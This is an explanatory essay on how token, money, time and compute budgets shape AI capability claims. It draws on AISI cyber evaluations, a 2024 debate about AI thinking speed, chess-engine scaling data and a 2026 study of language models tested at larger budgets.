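# Should AI Capability Claims Be Adjusted for Time and Compute?

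## What a capability claim leaves out, and the assumption behind leaving it out

A capability claim states that an AI system can do some task, such as repairing a computer program or breaking into a network. Companies use such claims to compare products, forecasters to judge how fast the field is moving, and governments to decide which systems need safeguards. Most of the claims rest on tests, in which evaluators have to stop each attempt at some point. The limit on what the system may use before then is its budget. Evaluators set budgets in tokens (the short chunks of text that a language model reads and writes), money, hours or computing operations. Some organisations publish these budgets, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, noted in March 2026 in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that the practice is not yet consistent.

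If capability claims omit the token budget, opposite claims about the same system can both be true. AISI runs a test called The Last Ones, in which an attacker has to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released in April 2026, was the first to complete both of AISI's practice networks. Each attempt at The Last Ones was allowed up to 100 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that no model finished the test on a budget of less than 30 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would therefore have correctly reported that Mythos Preview cannot take over this network, while one who stopped at 100 million could correctly report that it can.

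### Score as a function of budget

Both reports become precise once they state the budget. Let s(m, b) be the score of model m when each attempt may use a budget of at most b. The model's capability curve plots this score against b, and a plateau is a stretch of the curve where a larger budget adds almost nothing to the score.

McFadyen and colleagues build such a curve from finished attempts. They record the token count at which each attempt first reached its final score. The attempt scores zero at any budget below that count and its final score at any budget from there up. The curve shows the average over all attempts at each budget. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task with a cap of 10 million tokens. Three succeed, after 2, 4 and 9 million tokens, and two fail. The model's score is 0 at a budget of 1 million, 20 per cent at 3 million, 40 per cent at 5 million and 60 per cent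 at 10 million.

The inverse function is often more useful. Let b*(m, q) be the smallest budget at which model m reaches quality q. In the example, b* for a 60 per cent success rate is 9 million tokens. No budget in the tested range is enough for 80 per cent, and we can't tell from these attempts whether the model needs 20 million tokens or would fail to reach it at any budget.

An evaluator can draw the whole curve from one set of a model's completed long attempts by imposing lower limits afterwards. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of AI agents on attacking and defending computer systems, treats this as the most credible method. Luck then affects every point on the curve equally. But a system told it had only a million tokens might have worked more hurriedly, so a curve drawn from long attempts can understate what the system can do with a small budget.

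Such curves also never slope downwards, because they credit the best answer an attempt has produced so far, but users see the answer the system settles on. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most of their benchmarks. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, models found good answers and then abandoned them. A high score at a high budget may therefore depend on having something that tells the system whether its answer is right.

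### What each unit distorts

Tokens are the usual unit for language models because every attempt leaves a count of them. But token counts are hard to compare across models. Developers split text into tokens differently, and a large model performs more operations per token than a small one, so two systems that each use a million tokens may require very different amounts of computing. Evaluators also disagree about which tokens to count. An agent, which is a model that uses tools to work through many steps, rereads much of its earlier work at every step, and providers can store that text and charge less for it. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) lists several ways existing evaluations differ, including how they treat these cached tokens and how they price input.

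McFadyen and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared limits published by other evaluators, some of whom had capped tokens, some the number of turns an agent may take, and some the hours. For two programming benchmarks, they converted the published limits to tokens by counting how many tokens their own attempts had used by the point where each limit would have applied. A limit of 3.3 hours on TerminalBench came to about 7.3 million tokens, and 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro came to about 16 million. Faster or wordier models would have given different figures.

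Measuring cost in money lets a buyer compare an AI system with an employee, and it includes spending that a token count misses. *Beyond Success Rate* counted what its agents spent on calls to a paid search engine and a paid directory of internet domains, as well as on tokens. But prices depend on the provider and the date as well as the model. After a price cut, the same attempt costs less, although the system is no better at the task. Costs also vary between attempts with the same token cap. Under AISI's cap of 50 million tokens, attempts at its cyber tasks cost around $10 on average, while the most expensive cost just under $60.

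Elapsed time depends on the provider's hardware and how busy it is. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it does not report how long agents take because the figure varies so much with the provider and the setup. Elapsed time also doesn't reflect how many attempts run in parallel. A hundred one-hour attempts run at the same time finish within an hour but use a hundred times as much compute as one.

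Counting arithmetic operations comes closest to measuring the physical work and removes the provider's prices from the comparison. But outsiders rarely know how many operations a commercial model performs per token. The total also doesn't show the order in which operations must run. If each step needs the result of the one before, a thousand slow processors may finish later than one fast processor, even if together they can perform more operations per second.

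### Serial and parallel spending

That difference in order affects how a system uses its budget. Serial spending lengthens one attempt, so the agent can explore further, notice a mistake, go back and try again. Parallel spending runs several attempts at once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 10 per cent, that chance is about 65 per cent for ten attempts.

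If p is zero because the task needs a longer chain of work than a single attempt allows, the formula shows that running more attempts in parallel will not help. Even when one of ten attempts succeeds, it is little help to a user who has no checker to pick it out. Two evaluations with the same total budget can therefore give a system quite different opportunities to succeed.

Graphs of score against budget nearly always have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step multiplies the budget by the same factor. AISI found that success on its cyber tasks rises by roughly the same number of points each time the token budget doubles, and AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the same pattern for longer simulated attacks. As a formula, s ≈ a + c·log₂(b), where s is the score, b is the budget and c is the gain per doubling. This plots as a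 straight line on a logarithmic axis, which looks like steady progress and hides how many more tokens each gain takes than the last. If a doubling adds three points, the gain takes 1 million extra tokens when the budget goes from 1 to 2 million, and 32 million extra when it goes from 32 to 64 million. The required budget therefore grows exponentially with the score, and fifteen more points take 32 times as many tokens. A modest gap in score between two runs can reflect a very large gap in budget.

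### Time horizon counts human hours

A model's time horizon, a popular measure of capability, is based on how long tasks take people, though readers easily mistake it for the time the model takes. It is the task length at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50 per cent. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come largely from software engineering, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. It then fits a curve of the model's chance of success against task length and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

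The hours in a time horizon are hours of human work, used to measure how difficult a task is. A model with an eight-hour horizon has not necessarily run for eight hours. METR finds that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

A time horizon reported without the machine's own budget is as incomplete as a percentage score, because the budget still affects the result. AISI estimated one recent model's horizon on cyber tasks, at an 80 per cent success rate, under two token limits. The horizon was around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and around four hours with 50 million.

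### An argument about speed in 2024

For a long time, ignoring time and compute made little difference to evaluations. According to AISI, until late 2025 a larger budget rarely changed the result of a cyber test, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from errors, and their scores soon stopped rising. Many people also believe more generally that whatever a machine does slowly and expensively now, it will soon do quickly and cheaply. *LLMs can be faster*, a note on the essayist Gwern Branwen's website, gives one reason for this belief. No law of nature limits machines to the pace of human thought, so a chatbot that produces a few tokens a second is a poor guide to how fast later systems could be.

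In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 January 2024, the AI researcher Ege Erdil disputed the belief that AI thinks millions of times faster than a person. That belief comes from comparing a graphics chip, which ticks about a billion times a second, with a neuron, which fires at most about a hundred times a second. Erdil pointed out that one tick does no useful work. A matrix multiplication that uses the chip well takes about 100 microseconds, and a typical language model needs some 200 of them in sequence to produce one token. Each token therefore takes about 20 milliseconds, which gives 50 tokens per second, not far from the speed at which people read. The chip can serve many requests during those 20 milliseconds, so it produces far more tokens per second in total than it does for any single request.

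One commenter replied that what matters is how fast AI solves things, not operations or ticks. The commenter said that whenever people had got AI to do a task at all, it had done the task far faster than humans, as with arithmetic, text and pictures.

Erdil replied that "far faster" covers very different margins. He estimated that a language model writes about twenty times as fast as a quick typist, whereas a computer multiplies numbers at least ten billion times as fast as a person. More fundamentally, he called the commenter's claim a tautology, because people only say that AI can do a task once it beats the best humans at it under ordinary conditions. Nobody announced that computers had mastered Go when Go programs played like amateurs, although it would have been equally true to say that they played at a superhuman level, only very slowly.

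Another commenter denied that it was a tautology and cited correspondence chess, in which players take days over a move. This commenter argued that extra time had long helped people more than it helped programs in that form of the game. A further participant observed that the two were partly talking past each other. Erdil was giving more time only to the machine, while his critic was giving more time to both the machine and the person. Which side gains more from extra time is a separate question, and the history of chess programs is relevant to it.

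The participant who had untangled this then tried to find a version of the question worth asking, and was dissatisfied with each attempt:

- Is there anything that machines can do at human level if speed does not matter, but have not later come to do much faster than people? Trivially yes, since any task with a known but hopelessly slow method counts.
- Is there such a case if the machine may be only a few orders of magnitude slower than a person? Again trivially yes, because people have worked out some methods only very recently.
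- Is there such a case where a couple of decades of further work have not closed the gap? Trivially no, because until fairly recently computers gained several orders of magnitude in speed over such a period without any help from AI researchers.

The last "trivially" is too strong. That answer depends on the long run of improvement in chips, and it could be different for a task that machines first manage after that improvement has slowed. So much of the assumption's good record may also come from hardware.

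### Why "superhuman but slow" is cheap to claim

The trouble with allowing unlimited time is easiest to see in board games. A program that plays perfectly needs only a few lines of code. It uses exhaustive tree search, which follows every legal sequence of moves to the end of the game and chooses the move with the best guaranteed result. With about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns, a game of Go has around 10^360 possible sequences. A machine that examined 10^18 of them per second, more than any existing computer could manage, would need 10^342 seconds for its first move. That is 10^340 times as long as a person who thinks for 100 seconds. If computers became ten times faster every year, closing that gap would take 340 years.

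A commenter checking what Erdil meant suggested that, in this sense, people had superhuman Go as soon as they could write down an exhaustive search. Erdil agreed, but thought the Go programs he had in mind would have needed a far smaller handicap. The size of the handicap matters because a program that needs a thousand times a person's budget and one that needs 10^340 times that budget are both "superhuman but slow", but only the first gives anyone a reason to expect fast success soon.

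### A slow agent as a preview

Ajeya Cotra, who studies how fast AI may advance, used the idea in a form that avoids the absurd cases. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), she and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan debated whether the outside world limits the speed of AI progress. They discussed an experiment in which a small team of engineers would build an agent reliable enough to do someone's shopping or plan a wedding. The agent would check everything three times, which would make it too slow and expensive to sell. Cotra regarded such an agent as a "sneak peek at the future" and asked whether it would change Narayanan's mind.

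Narayanan said that it would be very convincing, since he, like Cotra, did not expect cost barriers to last. But when Cotra asked how the experiment would turn out if run then, he said he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing without new ideas could make agents reliable. The preview argument assumes that some affordable budget is already enough to reach the required quality, and that the budget needed will then shrink. Narayanan accepted the second premise but doubted the first. He suspected that the capability curve levelled off below the quality that shopping or wedding planning demands.

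AISI states the premise about cost more cautiously, writing that capabilities that were once prohibitively expensive may become cheaper and more accessible as the price per token falls. Neither version gives a date. Even forecasters who mention speed tend to be vague about it. For example, *How close is AI to taking my job*, from the research group Epoch AI, gave a 10 per cent chance that by the end of 2026 an AI could move an article from Google Docs to two websites "really slowly".

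### A version that evidence can test

Erdil himself suggested that the claim would have some content if it meant that the extra computing AI needs to match the best humans shrinks steeply over the years, so that systems go quickly from much slower than people to much faster. He thought there was some truth in that.

The full claim specifies a kind of task and a quality q. Let B(t) be the smallest budget with which any system available in year t can reach q, and let H be the budget a skilled person needs for the same result, in the same unit. When the unit is money, B(t)/H is the cost ratio. The assumption is that a ratio above 1 today will fall below 1 within T years. Anyone who believes this has to specify T and the largest starting ratio for which they expect it to hold. If the required budget falls by a factor f each year, a starting ratio R reaches 1 after log R / log f years.

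| Starting ratio | Budget halves each year | Falls threefold each year | Falls tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 10 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |
| 1,000,000 | 20 years | 12.6 years | 6 years |

The table assumes a constant rate, which may not hold. The choice of unit also matters, because a system can become cheaper than a person while remaining slower. Much depends on why the budget falls, which can happen in three main ways.

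Cheaper hardware lowers the price of every operation, even without progress in AI. It reduces running time less, because additional chips mostly allow more attempts at once, while the limit of 50 tokens per second in Erdil's calculation came from steps that have to run one after another.

Better models and algorithms reach the same quality with fewer operations, for instance by abandoning unproductive approaches sooner. The saving varies by task. McFadyen and colleagues found that, on four of six benchmarks, newer models used fewer output tokens for the tasks they could solve, but they found no clear change on advanced mathematics or on a test of expert knowledge.

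Developers can also run a slow, compute-heavy search on many problems, keep the answers that a checker accepts, and train a model to produce such answers directly. They run the search once, and each later attempt uses only the time and compute that the trained model needs. The savings depend on how closely new problems resemble the old ones. If every problem needs its own search, training on past answers helps little, and for some problems mathematicians have proved that no method can avoid most of the work.

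## Playing strength and thinking time in games

Board games offer the longest record of how a machine's results change with the time and compute it is given. The rules stay fixed, every game ends in a clear result, and a tester can double a program's thinking time and play thousands of games in a few days. The history of chess also covers the whole path the assumption describes, from a supercomputer that narrowly beat the world champion to home computers that beat every human player.

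### The Elo scale

Chess players and chess programs (known as engines) both have Elo ratings. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Under the Elo formula, equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. A 100-point lead raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.64, and a 400-point lead raises it to 0.91. The formula treats 64 wins and 36 losses the same as 28 wins and 72 draws, which matters when strong engines play each other.

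Elo ratings are logarithms of playing strength, as Neumann and Gros explain in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022). A player rated r has strength γ = 10^(r/400), and the first player's expected score in a game is γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂), that player's share of the combined strength. If every doubling of the budget adds 120 rating points, strength also doubles, and a player with twice the opponent's budget has an expected score of two-thirds. If the gain per doubling is smaller, strength grows more slowly than the budget.

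### The cost of looking further ahead

A classical engine chooses a move by searching possible continuations. If each position allows b moves, there are b^d lines of d moves, counting each side's moves separately. In chess, b is around 40, so there are about 6.6 trillion lines of eight moves.

Engines avoid most of that work with alpha-beta pruning, which Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore analysed in 1975. As soon as an engine finds one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it already has, it skips the other replies to that move. If it always tries the best move first, the number of lines falls to roughly b^(d/2), or about 2.6 million in the example, and it can search twice as far ahead on the same budget. The work still grows exponentially, because each further move multiplies it by the square root of b, about 6.

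Later programs reduced that multiplier. A participant in the forum thread *Hardware vs Software* put it at 4 in the early 1990s and 2 at the time of writing, a drop that would cut the computation needed for a 20-move search by a factor of about a million. Another participant objected that engines achieve this partly by ignoring more moves, so they play worse at any given depth. Doubling the computation adds about 0.4 of a move of depth with a multiplier of 6 and one full move with a multiplier of 2. For any fixed multiplier, each doubling adds the same depth, so the shape of the capability curve depends on how much strength each extra move adds.

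### How many points a doubling buys

Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, tested the effect of search depth in the late 1970s by playing Belle in twenty-game matches against a copy of itself that searched one move deeper. The version searching three moves deep scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-move version, which in turn scored 5.5 against the five-move version. Those scores correspond to rating gaps of about 240 and 170 points, though twenty games are too few to measure a single gap well, since the standard error is around 100 points. A larger set of matches followed between versions searching four to nine moves deep. The rule of thumb from that period was 250 rating points per move of depth, or about 100 per doubling of speed, but Thompson found that the gain fell off above a rating of about 2000.

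Later testers could play far more games. In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos played the engine Houdini 3 against a copy that could examine twice as many positions per move. The twelve matches ranged from 2,000 against 4,000 positions to 4.1 million against 8.2 million, with about 5,000 games in each of the lower matches and 1,000 in the highest. Doubling the positions added 303 rating points in the lowest match and 78 in the highest.

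The gain from a 64-fold increase in positions searched per move depends heavily on the starting point. Going from 2,000 to 128,000 adds 303 + 280 + 237 + 208 + 179 + 156 = 1,363 points. Going from 64,000 to 4.1 million adds only 713, and both ranges include the doubling from 64,000 to 128,000. Without that overlap, going from 128,000 to 8.2 million adds 635 points, less than half the gain in the lower range, and requires about 8 million extra positions per move, compared with 126,000.

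In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke started Stockfish 8 at 17.5 million positions per move and halved that budget twelve times. The first six halvings lowered its rating by 272 points and the last six by 1,127. The results for individual halvings are noisy because Hippke played only 100 games for some of them.

In October 2021 the website rebel13.nl published matches in which two of the strongest chess engines of the time, Stockfish 14 and Komodo Dragon 2.5, each played against copies of themselves that had more time. The average time per move ranged from one second to sixteen, and each doubling added between 15 and 55 points. The thread *Doubling of time control* gives results from 3,000-game matches for an older engine, Komodo 9.3.

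| Engine | Range of budgets | Gain from the first doubling | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houdini 3 | 2,000 to 8.2 million positions per move | 303 | 78 |
| Stockfish 8 | 4,300 to 17.5 million positions per move | 335 | 14 |
| Komodo 9.3 | Eight doublings of time | 144 | 51 |
| Komodo Dragon 2.5 | 1 to 16 seconds per move | 55 | 34 |
| Stockfish 14 | 1 to 16 seconds per move | 37 | 27 |

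### Why the curves flatten

Draws explain part of the flattening. The share of games drawn rose from 16 per cent in Laskos's lowest match to 64 per cent in the highest. Each draw pulls the score towards a half, which shrinks the measured gap even if the side with more time still wins most of the games that aren't drawn.

Laskos's counts allow a rough separation of the two effects. The side with the larger budget won 11 games for each one it lost in the first match, 5.2 in the sixth and 4.1 in the twelfth. The advantage from a doubling therefore shrank a good deal between the first and sixth matches. Between the sixth and twelfth, this ratio changed much less, while draws rose from 38 to 64 per cent. If the ratio had stayed at 5.2, the extra draws alone would have cut the gain from 156 points to about 87, compared with the actual figure of 78.

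One participant in *Doubling of time control* saw this as a flaw in the Elo model, because an engine that thinks for an hour clearly finds better moves than one that thinks for a second. Another replied that the ratings keep rising and only the differences between them shrink. Both points are fair, since an engine's moves may keep improving without changing the result if the opponent can already hold a draw.

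Playing an engine against itself probably exaggerates the gains too. According to Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Stockfish 13 rated about 631 points above Stockfish 3 in the Stockfish team's matches between its own versions. On a rating list that includes many other engines, the difference is 379. If self-play exaggerates the gains from thinking time by the same ratio, a 50-point gain in self-play corresponds to about 30 points against a mixed field.

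The gain from each doubling also depends on the engine. In the rebel13.nl tests, Fruit 2.1, a chess engine rated about 2700, gained between 112 and 124 points from every doubling, with no sign of flattening. Stockfish 14 gained at most 38 at the same speeds. Stockfish 11, which judges positions by rules its programmers wrote by hand, gained 54 to 88, while Stockfish 14 uses a neural network. Perhaps the network's evaluation immediately captures some of what the older version had to find by searching. Guid and Bratko (2007) examined more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games with three engines, and also found that diminishing returns depend on how well the engine evaluates positions, as well as on the position and, to some extent, the phase of the game.

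The search method can also cause a plateau. In *Efficient Thinking*, Alsakka (2026) tested two kinds of search with the same small neural network. One searched every line to the same depth and levelled off at a rating of about 2550. The other, Monte Carlo tree search, focuses more on promising lines and was still gaining about 55 points per doubling at the largest budget tested. An early version of Leela Chess Zero, another neural-network engine, levelled off much sooner than Houdini. In a 2018 test by Cscuile, *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling ID 10480 [Leela's Limit Reached]*, it gained only 1 to 7 points per doubling above 400,000 positions per move, a range where Houdini 3 gained around 100.

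Some of the steepness at the other end may arise because developers don't tune modern engines to play well on only 4,000 positions per move. Commenters on Hippke's experiment noted that developers test their engines mainly in fast games of a few million positions per move, and tune them for competitions with longer games.

Finally, playing strength has a limit, because no one can play better than perfectly. The limit is easiest to see in games for which perfect play is known, such as Connect Four. Neumann and Gros trained networks of different sizes to play it and compared them with a program that plays perfectly. Ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of network size and flattened only when the networks came within about 10 points of the perfect player. Nobody knows where the limit lies in chess. Laskos fitted a curve to the Houdini results and extrapolated that a perfect player would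 be rated about 4870, some 1,700 points above Houdini 3. Another participant in the thread added up the gains from Laskos's rule of thumb and got a figure about 300 points lower.

A capability curve can also be flat because the budget is far too small. In the 2026 forum discussion *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass described an artificial game in which working out who has won takes 24 hours of computing. An engine with two hours per game would do no better than one with one hour. So a plateau for one engine is weak evidence about what other engines could do, and even weaker evidence that performance on the task cannot improve further.

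### Trading training for search

Training can replace some of the search. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search it can replace in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides.

Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, a method that learns by playing against itself. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses those suggestions to look ahead. The search plays better than the network alone, so training adjusts the network towards the moves the search chose. Jones varied the training compute by changing the network's depth and width and the length of the training run, and saved about 2,800 snapshots. During training, every search examined 64 positions.

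The snapshots then played each other, with 1,024 games for each pair. Jones also matched the best ones against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of this size, and set perfect play at zero on the rating scale. As training compute increased, the best achievable rating stayed near random play at first, then rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase, and levelled off at perfect play. Each one-step increase in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

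To measure the trade-off between training compute and play-time compute, Jones took snapshots of networks trained on the 9×9 board and varied the search at play time from 1 position to 512. Larger searches made the same network much stronger, up to a plateau. Jones then compared all the combinations of training and search that reached a given rating. With ten times as much training compute, a network needed about one-fifteenth as much compute at play time to reach the same rating.

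Suppose a network needs to search 225 positions per move to reach some rating. With ten times the training, a network of the same size would need to search about 15, and with a hundred times the training, it would need to search 1. More training couldn't reduce the search further, because choosing a move takes at least one run of the network.

Jones had expected that improving play would take much less compute during play than during training, and at first found the result surprising. The paper's explanation is that search has to improve play only in the current position, whereas training has to improve it across every position that might come up. Whether extra training reduces total compute depends on how much the network will play. Let C be the compute used for the original training and P the compute used for search over the network's lifetime. Ten times the training reduces the total if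 10C + P/15 is less than C + P, which means that P must be more than about 9.6 times C.

This is good evidence for the assumption, since it shows a slow player turning into a fast one of equal strength. But it comes from small boards on which perfect play was achievable. Neumann and Gros found that doubling the training compute added about 66 points in Connect Four and Pentago, compared with roughly 150 in Hex, and could not explain the difference.

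### Chess with little or no search

Alsakka's experiments test how well a chess program can play without search. The network has 3.45 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It learned from 394 million positions that Stockfish had already analysed, which means much of its skill came from Stockfish's earlier searches.

| Search per move | Time per move | Rating on Alsakka's scale |
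|---|---|---|
| None (one run of the network) | about 2 milliseconds | 2448 |
| 800 simulations | about 1.3 seconds | 2734 |
| 3,200 simulations | about 3.8 seconds | 2839 |
| 12,800 simulations | about 14 seconds | 2967 |

The largest search adds 519 rating points and takes about 7,000 times as long. These ratings come from games against versions of Stockfish that had only a few hundredths of a second per move, so they are not comparable with human ratings. The network without search scored only about 2150 against an earlier set of weaker opponents.

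More training was a weaker substitute for search here than in Hex. Eight times as much training data added about 90 points, or 30 per doubling, roughly half the gain from doubling the search. Networks up to twice as large brought no measurable improvement.

Alsakka's paper also describes an easy mistake to make when comparing systems at different budgets. A new way of organising the search seemed to be as strong as the old one and 4.8 times faster, but the ratings had a margin of error of 89 points. When the two played thousands of games against each other, the new one was about 200 points weaker with the same number of simulations, and there was no clear difference when they had the same time. A claim of equal quality at a lower budget requires measuring both quality and budget precisely.

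### From Deep Blue to the home computer

IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match that ended on 11 May 1997, as Hsu recounts in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999). The games used standard tournament time limits, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. Deep Blue needed an exceptional amount of hardware to play within those limits: 30 processors and 480 specialised chess chips. Coding Horror's *Chess* gives its speed as 200 million positions per second.

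Ordinary computers caught up with Deep Blue within a decade. In November 2003 the program X3D Fritz, running on a machine with four Intel processors, drew a four-game match with Kasparov. Hippke estimates that programs on home computers passed the best humans in about 2005 or 2006. Coding Horror tested a home computer with a type of chip that Intel introduced in 2006. It examined 4.45 million positions per second, about a forty-fifth of Deep Blue's rate, so the later programs needed to examine far fewer positions to play as well.

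Hippke gauged how much chess software had improved by estimating how well Stockfish 8 would have played on old machines. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) concluded that it would have reached Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1994. A year later, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* moved the date to 1997, using chess speeds measured on old processors instead of general estimates of their power. Both papers assume that software designed for modern machines would work as well on old ones with little memory. If the later date is right, an ordinary computer running Stockfish 8 could have matched Kasparov in the year of the Deep Blue match.

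However, the advantage of better software is not always largest when computing power is limited. Neural-network engines can outplay classical ones on modern hardware, but *Measuring hardware overhang* found that Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine, needed about twice as much computing as the classical Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on a slow processor.

Hippke also ran the comparison in the other direction, giving old software more compute. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same eight years, processors that cost less than $1,000 became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. Together, these improvements amount to a factor of 256, so the hardware budget needed for that quality of play halved every year.

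The eightfold gain in hardware would have closed 30 to 50 per cent of the rating gap between the two versions, depending on whose ratings you use, and software accounts for the rest. These figures come only from fast games. Hippke expected a similar result in slower games but had not tested them.

The split between hardware and software also depends on the level of play. To play as well as Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, modern software needs about 50 times less computing, while better hardware has cut the cost of that computing by a factor of well over 1,000. Hardware therefore looks more important for reaching Fritz's level. But no practical amount of hardware brings a 1990s program up to the level of a modern engine. When both ran on the same modern computer, Rebel 6.0, from one of the strongest program families of the 1980s and 1990s, lost all 1,000 games against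 Stockfish.

Chess thus clearly supports the assumption that expensive ability soon becomes cheap, since play that had required a supercomputer was possible on a home computer in less than ten years. But both causes of the fall in cost were unusually strong. Processors were improving quickly, and programmers could test every change to the software by playing thousands of games.

### Correspondence chess and the effect of the clock

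People also play better with more time, so whether a person or a computer is stronger can depend on the time limit. Computers won first at fast chess. In 1994 the program ChessGenius beat Kasparov in a game with a shorter time limit than classical tournament chess, three years before Deep Blue beat him in a match at the classical limit.

If a person gains h rating points from each doubling of thinking time and an engine gains m, with h larger than m, an engine that is ahead by D points loses its lead after D/(h − m) doublings. Going from three minutes per move to three days, as in correspondence chess, is about ten and a half doublings. A person who gained only 20 points more than the engine from each doubling would therefore make up a deficit of about 210 points.

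Good measurements of how much people gain from extra time are lacking, but correspondence players have described how they used it. They are allowed to use engines, so for decades the games have been between people working with engines. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* says that players and engines researched openings together, so it is a mistake to think that the engine did all the work.

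In American Chess Magazine's *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship in 2022, describes a sacrifice that the computer endorsed only after he had made it analyse the positions that followed. His article *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) discusses a position in which engines of the time preferred a line that won a pawn but led to a drawn endgame. In both cases the person helped by directing the engine to positions it would otherwise have neglected. Running the engine for longer from the original position might have done much less.

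Such help can rarely show in recent results, because almost every game is drawn. Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win one game, without success, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). Setting aside an apparent clerical error and the games of a player who seems to have forfeited, the magazine counted one decisive result in 120 games. For the next final, which ended in August 2025, the International Correspondence Chess Federation's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) records 126 draws and 10 wins. All 10 wins resulted from one player's sudden death, and the ten opponents who received them shared the title.

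Some observers conclude that anyone can now draw with a correspondence champion by running Stockfish on a laptop. Edwards calls this a fantasy and attributes the draws to the enormous amount of work every top player puts in. The results fit both explanations, because if nearly every game is a draw, a person could contribute a lot or nothing without changing the score. A better test would be to enter engines without human help in the same tournament and start the games from positions that are hard to defend.

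Organisers have begun to try harder starting positions, though their aim is to make tournaments livelier. Participants in the thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025) discuss a correspondence event with imposed openings like those in engine championships, which use unbalanced positions to avoid endless draws. Another proposal keeps the normal openings but would give three of the four points to a player who ends a drawn game with more material, as a reader explains in a comment under ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* (2025).

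## Language models tested at different budgets

A chess engine given twice as much thinking time nearly always plays at least slightly better. With language models, the effect of a larger budget depends much more on the task. Ten times as many tokens can turn failures into successes on one benchmark and make almost no difference on another. McFadyen and colleagues provide broad evidence on where extra tokens help, from 12 models and seven benchmarks with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt, although not every model was tested on every benchmark.

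### How the study worked

The main experiment tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Each model attempted up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. TerminalBench tasks require using a computer's command line, and SWE-Bench Pro tasks require changing real software projects. FrontierMath contains advanced mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions from many disciplines. HealthBench grades replies in medical conversations against criteria that doctors wrote.

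The researchers added AISI's existing results from The Last Ones and 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to find a weakness in a small target system and retrieve hidden text.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. To let attempts run beyond that limit, the researchers had the model replace its earlier work with a summary whenever the text exceeded 130,000 tokens. The model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, but a second language model ended the attempt if it judged three answers in a row to be equivalent.

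Every model made five attempts at each task without feedback, receiving only an acknowledgement after each answer. In five more attempts, it learned after each answer whether it was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the attempt ended at the first fully correct answer. The researchers used the same simple methods throughout, so a setup tailored to one benchmark might produce larger gains.

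### Gains beyond the usual budgets

For each benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at their own budget limit with the score at the highest budget other evaluators typically used.

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Tested budget | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
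| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The last column divides the gain by the number of times the budget doubled. The gain on TerminalBench looks small mainly because the budget rose by only 37 per cent, and per doubling it is not far below the gain on FrontierMath. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, however, are nearly flat over these budget ranges.

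The FrontierMath figure is the least certain. The test set had only 12 problems, so each one counts for 8.3 points, and the gain varied so much between models that the study reports it as 11.7 plus or minus 11.0.

AISI's blog post about this work reports a much larger improvement on the two software benchmarks, about 25 per cent, because it measures from a smaller token budget. TerminalBench's rules allow between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours per task, with a median of 15 minutes. McFadyen and colleagues translated this range into roughly 1 million to 7.3 million tokens. They measured the gain from 7.3 million tokens, while the blog post measures it from 1 million, so most of the improvement on TerminalBench comes before 7.3 million. Since half the tasks have limits of 15 minutes or less, the lower starting point is closer to what a typical published attempt could use.

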